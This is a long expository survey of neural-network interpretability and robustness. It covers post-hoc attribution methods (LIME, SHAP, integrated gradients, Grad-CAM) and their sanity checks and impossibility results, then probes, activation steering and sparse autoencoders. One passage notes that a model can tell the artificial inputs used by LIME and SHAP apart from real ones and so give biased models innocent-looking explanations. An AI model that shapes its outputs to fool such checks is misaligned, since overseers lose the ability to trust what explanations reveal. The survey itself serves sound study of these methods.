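# Transparency, interpretability and robustness: layers added to a neural network or properties of what it learns

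## What separates an added layer from a learned property

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts on many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so people often cannot say why a network gave a particular output, and a change to the input that no person would notice can make the output wrong. To address these problems, engineers can attach something to the finished network, such as a program that scores how much each part of an image mattered or a filter that screens inputs. They can also change the training so that the network itself is easier to interpret or harder to fool.

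A deep network, meaning one with many layers of computation, can be divided into two parts. The encoder takes an input x, such as an image or a sentence, and produces a list of numbers f(x), called the *representation*. The readout turns that list into a prediction. In an image classifier, the readout can be as simple as c(x) = Wf(x) + b, in the notation of *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (2020). Each row of W holds the weights for one class, b holds a fixed offset for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A language model works in much the same way, with one score for every word or word fragment that could come next. A patient person could check the readout by hand, but the numbers it adds up have no labels, and the encoder that produced them may have billions of weights.

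### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used "interpretable" as if it had one technical meaning when it had several. He mainly distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns whatever else one can extract from an existing model.

Transparency has three senses. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and weights in reasonable time. A short decision tree qualifies, but a deep one may not, and neither does a linear model with thousands of variables. Lipton therefore does not consider any family of models inherently interpretable. A model has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree represents patients whose diastolic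 blood pressure exceeds 150. These meanings can still mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. We can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but no one can prove this for deep networks.

Deep networks fail the first sense and the third. Work on making them readable therefore mostly aims at decomposability.

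A *post-hoc explanation* is computed from a network that wasn't trained to provide it. It might be a saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output, a written justification, or a set of similar past cases. Lipton observes that people also explain themselves post hoc, and that the process they use to explain a decision may differ from the one they used to make it. An explanation of a network can likewise differ from what the network computes. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the explanation matches the computation, and most of the disputes in this field are about it.

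*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) later formalized an idea close to simulatability. It defines a model as interpretable to a person if the answer they infer from its input, translated into human terms, always matches the model's translated output. Interpretability therefore depends on the user, and it comes in degrees because the two answers may match on only some inputs. Nobody can check every input, since even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Barbiero and colleagues therefore split the model into one part that maps the input to a few concepts and another that maps those concepts to a label, so that the person has to reason only about the concepts. Interpretability then depends on whether each concept means what its name suggests.

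### Two kinds of robustness

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a model classifies an input x correctly, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. The size of δ, measured for example by the largest change to any single pixel, is at most ε, a limit small enough that the correct label stays the same. If the model's prediction changes, x + δ is an adversarial example. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes the attacker's problem as a search for the input within distance ε of x that maximises the model's loss, the number that measures how wrong the model is.

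In practice, a search for the worst-case input can miss it. *Robust accuracy*, the share of inputs a model still gets right under a specified attack, is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against a better attacker. *Clean accuracy* is the share it gets right on unaltered inputs.

Inputs can also change without an adversary, as when a camera blurs an image or a hospital buys a new machine. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) distinguishes robustness to corruption from adversarial robustness. Robustness to corruption is average accuracy over a set of ordinary degradations, which in that benchmark consists of 15 types at five levels of severity each. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small perturbation, which can be very low even when the average is high.

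Sometimes using the model causes the shift. Lipton retells a case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the hospital's records, these patients had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

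### Features, and how three fit into two dimensions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in its activation space, the space in which each representation is a point. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions and loosely settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. They concede that this definition is slightly circular. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction Wᵢ, the representation is the sum of all the xᵢWᵢ, and a later layer can read a feature by multiplying the representation by that feature's direction.

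In *superposition*, a network encodes more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can contain only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a network can encode far more than n features if their directions overlap somewhat. This overlap is called interference.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. It represents rock, paper and scissors as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with rock at (1/2, √3/2), paper at (1/2, −√3/2) and scissors at (−1, 0). The dot product of each arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2.

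| Features present | Representation | Reading for rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | (1/2, √3/2) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 |
| Rock and paper | (1, 0) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When rock is the only feature present, a layer that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the right answer. When two features are present, it recovers the right pair at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel, so the network gives the same output as it does for an empty input. Elhage and colleagues measure what fraction of a dimension a feature gets by dividing the fourth power of its length by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. Here, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two-thirds of a dimension.

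Storing more features than there are dimensions helps a network only when the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

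If this packing does carry over, single neurons will respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and reading a finished network neuron by neuron will be misleading. Separating the packed features may not be enough either. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share space only because they rarely occur together from features that share it because they are related, as the three hand signs are. In the second case, the way the features are arranged also carries information.

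### A test for sorting methods

A component is an *add-on layer* if the network still works as before without it. A *built-in property* comes from the network's training or structure and remains when every add-on is gone.

| Method | What it does | What happens on removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Scores parts of the input by how the output changes when a reference value replaces them | Predictions stay the same and the scores disappear | Added interpretability |
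| Concept bottleneck | Passes every prediction through a layer of human-named concepts | The path from input to prediction breaks | Built-in interpretability |
| Randomized smoothing | Classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote | The classifier runs as before, without the protection | Added robustness |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on an attacker's altered inputs | There is nothing to remove, since the weights hold the property | Built-in robustness |

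Robustness and readability belong in one discussion because adversarial training can shape a network's representations as well as defend it. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) treats this training as a constraint on which features a network can learn.

Some methods don't fit clearly into either category. A *retrofit* changes a finished network, usually with some retraining, to give it a built-in property. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes one for RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model. Suppose an explanation identifies three words in a sentence as the reason for a prediction. We can check this by deleting the words and seeing whether the prediction changes. But an ordinary classifier hasn't been trained on sentences with missing words, so the prediction may change only because the input is unfamiliar.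 The retrofit retrains the model with some words masked out, without changing its architecture. Sentences with missing words are then familiar inputs, so a changed prediction is better evidence that the deleted words mattered.

By this test, the explanations are an added layer, because a search algorithm outside the network still finds them, and removing it would not affect any prediction. The network's weights encode a learned tolerance for missing words, which makes it possible to check the explanations. Even the researchers closest to the method have classified it differently at different times. The 2024 paper presents it as a new paradigm, while Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, count masking as inherent interpretability, at least for questions about which inputs mattered.

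### Which kind to want

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for building interpretability into a model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions about things like bail and medical care call for *inherently interpretable models*, in which the parts that compute a prediction also explain it. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would be equivalent to the black box and could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which ones.

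A second model built to explain the first can also predict its outputs correctly but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both inputs correlate with race, so a second model could reproduce its outputs fairly well with a rule based on race, but it would be a mistake to treat that rule as the explanation. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

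Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a machine-learned list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models and repairing the data.

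This is good evidence about tables whose columns already mean something. Deep networks mostly work on pixels and text, where Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define and claims only that some forms of it come without a loss of accuracy. She also acknowledges that the optimisation problems can be computationally hard, that the work needs experts in the subject, and that companies earn money from keeping models secret. Her argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower claim, such as that deleting one word would lower a score by a certain amount, can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model's behaviour.

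Defenders of post-hoc methods start from the models people already use. Lipton points out that an opaque model can be interpreted afterwards without reducing its predictive performance, and he worries that insisting on transparent models in medicine could hinder better care. Madsen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most firms take general-purpose models off the shelf and lack the staff to build their own, so far more of them can use a method that works on any network. In drug discovery, an explanation only has to suggest a hypothesis that an experiment can then test. One of Rudin's own examples also supports post-hoc methods. A network reading x-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which reflected the equipment rather than the patient's condition, and she writes that even an explanation tool would have exposed this. Lipton still cautions that anyone who tunes explanations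 to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

In 2024, Madsen and colleagues found problems with both inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation methods. Models described as inherently interpretable often constrain only one part of the network. Attention, for instance, is a readable weighted sum, but in older language models it summed over vectors in which a recurrent network had already mixed the words together, so one could infer little about a word from a high weight at its position. Post-hoc methods are repeatedly proposed and then debunked. Importance scores that are all said to be faithful disagree with one another, and classifiers trained to find grammar inside a network do about as well when the network is untrained.

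They sketch three possible solutions. The first optimises the model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it, though an explainer trained alongside the model can learn to encode the answer in its explanation. The second uses masking, which makes faithfulness measurable, but the best explanation is still hard to find. The third has the model explain itself in words, as chatbots do, but they knew of no way to make those explanations faithful. They present these as ideas rather than results, which seems right.

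### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, an AI developer, turned the demand for faithfulness into a checklist in August 2026. A model is inherently interpretable, for a given type of explanation, if its training secures five things:

1. Nativeness: the variables that the explanation names take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts in advance how far the output score will move when somebody changes one of those variables, with an error of at most ξ.
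3. Validity: such changes stay within the kinds of altered state that training covered.
4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable fits what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the named variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the model reports the remainder openly.

The first three concern cause and effect inside the model, and the other two concern meaning. An explanation can get the causes right and the meaning wrong. For example, if a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the explanation can still correctly predict the effect of changing that variable, even though the label is incomplete. Coverage guards against explanations whose concepts account for little of the output. If each output score is a sum of concept contributions plus a remainder, agreement is exact by simple algebra, even if the remainder makes up nearly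 all of the score.

Guide Labs builds models to this specification, including the language model Steerling-8B, so its researchers wrote a standard they expected their own product to meet. They claim only that it covers specified questions about a model, not that every neuron is understandable. But the definition leaves ξ and ζ open, and a rather opaque model would pass if they were chosen leniently enough.

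## Explaining a finished network by scoring its inputs

Many explanations of a finished network assign a score to each part of the input, such as a column in a table, a word or a pixel. Researchers call these parts "features", which here doesn't mean directions in activation space, and they call the scoring *feature attribution*. Like other post-hoc explanations, the scores don't reduce the network's accuracy or require retraining, but it is hard to say what they mean.

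The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. It can miss the effects of larger changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and must account for the whole output. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients deal with this by comparing the input with more distant ones.

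### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, without using the network's weights or activations.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. A list z′ holds a 1 for each part that is present and a 0 for each part that is absent.
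2. Make thousands of altered copies z by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the network f on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Find the linear model g(z′) = w·z′ that minimises the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², with at most K non-zero weights. These weights are the explanation.

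To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words LIME should find. It recovered more than 90% of them on average. They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

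These are favourable cases, because the classifiers were simple or the flaw was easy to see in a patch of the image. LIME can't express every reason for a prediction. For example, no set of patches explains why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro". Two runs can also give different weights, because LIME samples at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that its explanations carry uncertainty that users should not overlook.

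### SHAP

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Start with no inputs, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes as each one arrives. An input's score is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include input i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

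Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered explanations that express a model's output as a constant plus one score per input. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties together: the constant and the scores add up to the actual output, absent inputs score zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

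Most networks can't run with an input missing, so SHAP defines v(S) as the network's average output over the values the absent inputs might take, given the ones that are present. This average is hard to compute, so SHAP usually treats the inputs as independent and fills the gaps with values from other examples. M inputs form 2ᴹ possible sets, so SHAP also samples the sets. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are the Shapley values.

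### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each input travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the function that goes flat at x = 1, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness. The calculation takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network, while exact Shapley values for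 an image of 100 by 100 pixels would involve 10,000! orderings of the pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they then prove uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. Even a correct proof doesn't settle which method to use, because SHAP has a uniqueness theorem too and the two methods can disagree. Suppose f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the output stays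 at zero until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name for image networks built from convolutional layers. The last of these layers holds a stack of small maps, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a class score over each map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a heat map of the regions that favoured the class. The method needs no baseline, but the heat map is too coarse to single out pixels.

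### A choice the network never made

Suppose an alarm rings only when two sensors are both on, so that f = x₁x₂. Both are on now, so the output f(1, 1) is 1. How much of that output is due to each sensor?

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

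The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through points (α, α). The gradient of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line and averages 0.5, so x₁ scores 0.5. By symmetry, x₂ also scores 0.5. If the line starts at (1, 0) instead, x₁ doesn't change and scores 0, while x₂ moves from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 1 and scores 1.

The function f is the same in every row. Only the baseline changes, from an alarm with both sensors off to one with the first sensor already on, and nothing in f favours either. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, but it is exactly zero at both of these. For vision, they suggest a black image as the baseline. Any pixel that is already black in the input matches that baseline, so it scores zero even if it belongs to the object that the network recognised.

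Using LIME involves the same choice, since it requires deciding what an absent part looks like. Its scores also need not add up to the whole output. If absent means 0 and the four on-off combinations count equally, the best-fitting w gives each sensor 1/3, so the scores add up to 2/3 when the alarm's output is 1. Kernel SHAP avoids this by forcing the fit to be exact when every input is present and when none is, which brings the scores back to 0.5 each.

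The choice of scoring method matters much less for a linear model. If the inputs are independent, SHAP scores each one as its weight times its distance from its average, and integrated gradients uses the distance from the baseline instead. The user can recover the weight from either score. Interactions between inputs, which deep networks are good at learning, make the split of credit arbitrary.

### Randomizing the network

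An explanation of a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. In the first test, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones, block by block from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency map after each step with the original. They did the same to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the second test, they trained the smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

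| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object stays visible, but the signs of the scores soon bear no relation to the originals | Signs change, but the outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation, a gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network | No change | Map changes but still highlights plausible parts |

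Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so its map shows a noisy outline of the object even when the network is random. Guided backpropagation produced maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. A person who judges maps by eye could therefore accept one that has nothing to do with what the network learned.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, and failing them may matter less than it seems to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. The original results are also sometimes cited imprecisely. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites sanity checks against gradient-based methods "like Grad-CAM", although Grad-CAM passed the checks of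 Adebayo and colleagues.

### What a complete score cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that it isn't safe to infer from SHAP or integrated gradients that raising an input with a positive score would raise the output, or that an input with a zero score doesn't matter. People often make both inferences.

The reason is clear with a single input, where completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′). Two networks can agree at x and at x′ while one is rising and the other falling as they pass through x. Their scores are identical, so the score can't show whether a small increase in the input would raise the output. The theorem extends this to many inputs, for any method that is complete and that treats each input separately when the model is a sum of separate effects. Whatever rule a user applies to such scores, its worst-case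 rates of true positives and true negatives sum to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

The proof needs a family of models flexible enough to behave in any given way near x and to bend elsewhere, which includes neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. The result also describes the worst case, and trained networks may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this possibility with a calculation and an experiment. For the simple curves axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline is suitable, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

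The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and took 20 test examples from each dataset. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then tested whether each method's scores could predict which direction raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. On simple tabular data, the gradient and LIME could do better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, though the experiment tested single pixels, and people usually read maps of these scores by region.

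The gradient does better on the sensitivity question because it depends only on the network's behaviour at x, while complete scores also depend on what happens near the baseline, which may be far away. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient's answer is always correct if the change is small enough.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

As with the deleted words in the RoBERTa example, blanking out part of an input may change the output only because the altered input is unfamiliar to the network. An image with a greyed-out patch or a patient record assembled from two patients can be just as unfamiliar. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to tests that delete the top-scoring pixels and measure the drop in output, and they suspected that the mixed inputs needed for Shapley values had the same problem. Explanations that rely on artificial inputs can also be deceived,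 because a model can distinguish those inputs from real ones and give unbiased outputs only on them. Jia and colleagues point to work in which LIME and SHAP produced innocent explanations for biased models.

Masked training, which the RoBERTa retrofit uses, fixes this. It pushes the network to output the probability of each label given the inputs that remain visible, because doing so minimizes the average loss. The network therefore learns to treat a masked input as roughly "unknown", and the change in output measures the information lost. Madsen and colleagues noted in 2024 that others had done the same with GPT-2, an early language model. Steerling-8B has its mask baseline from the start of training.

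Masking also takes the comparison from the training data rather than from the user. Suppose the first sensor is on 90% of the time, the second is on 10% of the time, and the two are independent. With both on, hiding the first lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.9, while hiding the second lowers it to 0.1. The second sensor gets most of the credit because it is rarely on. But this approach requires retraining the network, and the main attraction of these methods was that they could explain a model without retraining it.

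### Equally accurate models, contradictory explanations

Even a perfect explanation of one network may not hold for another that works just as well, which is called *explanatory multiplicity*. Suppose two columns in a table, x₁ and x₂, are nearly always equal. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make almost the same predictions, but scoring their inputs would give all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. Which model training produces may depend on the random starting weights.

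*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalizes the example into a theorem that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that it orders every pair of inputs. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it can't be faithful to both unless it leaves x₁ and x₂ unordered. The paper also estimates how unequal the scores become. For gradient-boosted trees, a common method for tabular data, it derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the scores, where ρ is the correlation, though it then adjusts the formula to fit experiments. At a correlation of 0.9, the unadjusted ratio is about 5.

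Averaging the scores of many models would give x₁ and x₂ equal credit, but the average describes the group rather than the model in use. The problem also affects any advice based on the scores. A refused loan applicant could be advised to change one thing based on this year's model and another based on next year's, even if both models were equally accurate. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs see this as a reason to fix the concepts and the mask baseline before training, so that explanations of different runs at least use the same concepts and baseline. Different runs could still learn to rely on different inputs.

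### Narrow questions and direct checks

The best case for these methods is that they suggest things to check. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94.0% on its test set. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A version trained without many such words scored lower on the same test set, at 88.6%, but higher on newly collected web pages, at 69.0% against 57.3% for the original. The explanation didn't have to be exactly right to be useful, because the researchers tested it by retraining the classifier and trying it on new data.

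When the question is specific enough, the user may not need a scoring method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times over the range of changes that matter and recording what happens. This works on a closed model and doesn't reduce accuracy, and the answer is observed directly, though only for the changes tried. Checks of explanations should also cover different groups of people separately. Cresswell cites work showing that post-hoc explanations of neural networks are quite often more faithful for some groups than for others, so explanations that are faithful on average can still mislead about particular people.

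Insurers, lenders and medical researchers already use post-hoc explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study in which Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to find which eligibility criteria for clinical trials could be dropped. Liu and colleagues took a value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of deaths between treatment groups. The impossibility theorem is stated for inputs that vary continuously, while a criterion is either included or not, but the inference can fail here too. Suppose that either of two criteria alone would raise the ratio by 0.1, and that together they leave it unchanged. Each raises the ratio by 0.1 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.1 if it is added second, so both have a Shapley value of zero. Yet dropping either one from the pair would raise the ratio by 0.1, which the researchers could find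 out by recomputing the ratio without it.

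## Reading concepts from the activations of a finished network

Input scores show, at best, which words or pixels mattered to a network. They don't show how the network interpreted them, such as whether it treated "bank" as a lender or the side of a river. To find that out, researchers study the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They either choose a concept and look for it there, or train a second program to extract candidate concepts, which they then name. All these tools are layers added to the network, but the concepts they find, if real, are part of the network.

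### Probes and interventions

A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents tense, for example, we can run it on a few thousand sentences labelled as past or present and record the activations h at one layer. We then fit weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for present-tense ones. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, that layer holds information about tense, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it.

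The network may still not use that information, as Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs point out. Suppose the activations are two numbers, (h₁, h₂), and the output depends only on h₁. If h₂ encodes tense, a probe with weights (0, 1) can read it perfectly, but setting h₂ to zero would never change the output. A probe can also miss the direction the network does use. If h₁ and h₂ both encode tense, the probe may rely on h₂ while the network relies on h₁. Erasing h₂ would then wrongly suggest that tense doesn't affect the output.

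To find out what a network uses, researchers therefore have to intervene on its activations. If h is an activation vector and v is a direction of length 1, *ablation* removes the component of h along v, replacing h with h − (h·v)v. *Steering* adds more of v, replacing h with h + αv. A *swap* exchanges the components of h along two directions and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) shows that a direction can affect a model's output in one task but not in another, even when a probe would find it in both. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from their employer Anthropic, a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it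 named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers could detect "Spanish" in the activations during every task, and they got much the same result with eight passages.

### Undoing superposition with a dictionary

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is meant to find concepts that a probe would miss because nobody thought to look for them. It is a second network that rewrites each activation of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. This might separate the first network's features if it packs many of them into few dimensions and only a few are active at a time.

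An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into a much longer code z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc), in which most numbers are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary entries. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some SAEs replace the second term with a limit on the number of active entries. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest numbers in each code.

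The arrows for rock, paper and scissors show why this might work. With those three arrows as its dictionary, an SAE codes rock as (1, 0, 0), rebuilds it exactly and incurs a penalty of λ. A dictionary of four arrows pointing right, left, up and down also rebuilds rock exactly, but it uses 0.5 of "right" and 0.87 of "up", for a penalty of 1.37λ. Averaged over the three signs, the penalty is 1.24λ for the four arrows and λ for the true features, so training should favour the true features. Researchers hope the same holds for a language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on activations of 2,304 numbers.

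### How an entry gets its label

A dictionary entry is only a direction, so somebody has to work out what it stands for. Korznikov and colleagues used a common automatic procedure. For each entry, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to describe what the passages had in common. They then gave another copy of GPT-4o-mini the description, along with 50 passages that activated the entry and 50 that didn't, and asked it to tell the two groups apart. The entry's interpretability score is the second copy's accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

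The procedure began with single neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) recount in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* how Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in one version of GPT-2. They scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. The correlation between predicted and actual activity reached 0.8 for only about 1,000 neurons. Neurons that respond to mixtures of unrelated things are hard to describe in a phrase, which is one reason researchers turned to SAEs.

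Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the second language model's skill at matching patterns rather than a good label. The language models that write labels also tend to make them too broad, and a label can't include a concept that is missing from the passages used to find it. Such scores also test only whether a label predicts when an entry is active. To check what the entry does, somebody has to steer the network with it and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.

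Even a rough label can help with debugging. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a user whose emotion classifier keeps making mistakes, although the words highlighted as important to its predictions look sensible. Concepts extracted from its activations suggest that it hardly separates fear from sadness. The user therefore checks the data and finds that two sources number the emotions differently.

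### SAEs with random parts

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, at varying strengths. They trained four leading types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average.

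In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, with one matching only 3 out of 3,200.

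TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features could be found in such data. The other SAEs learned different directions that add up to much the same activations. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit left less room for such alternatives. They also note that the artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real networks. However, a separate benchmark with correlated features gave a similar ranking.

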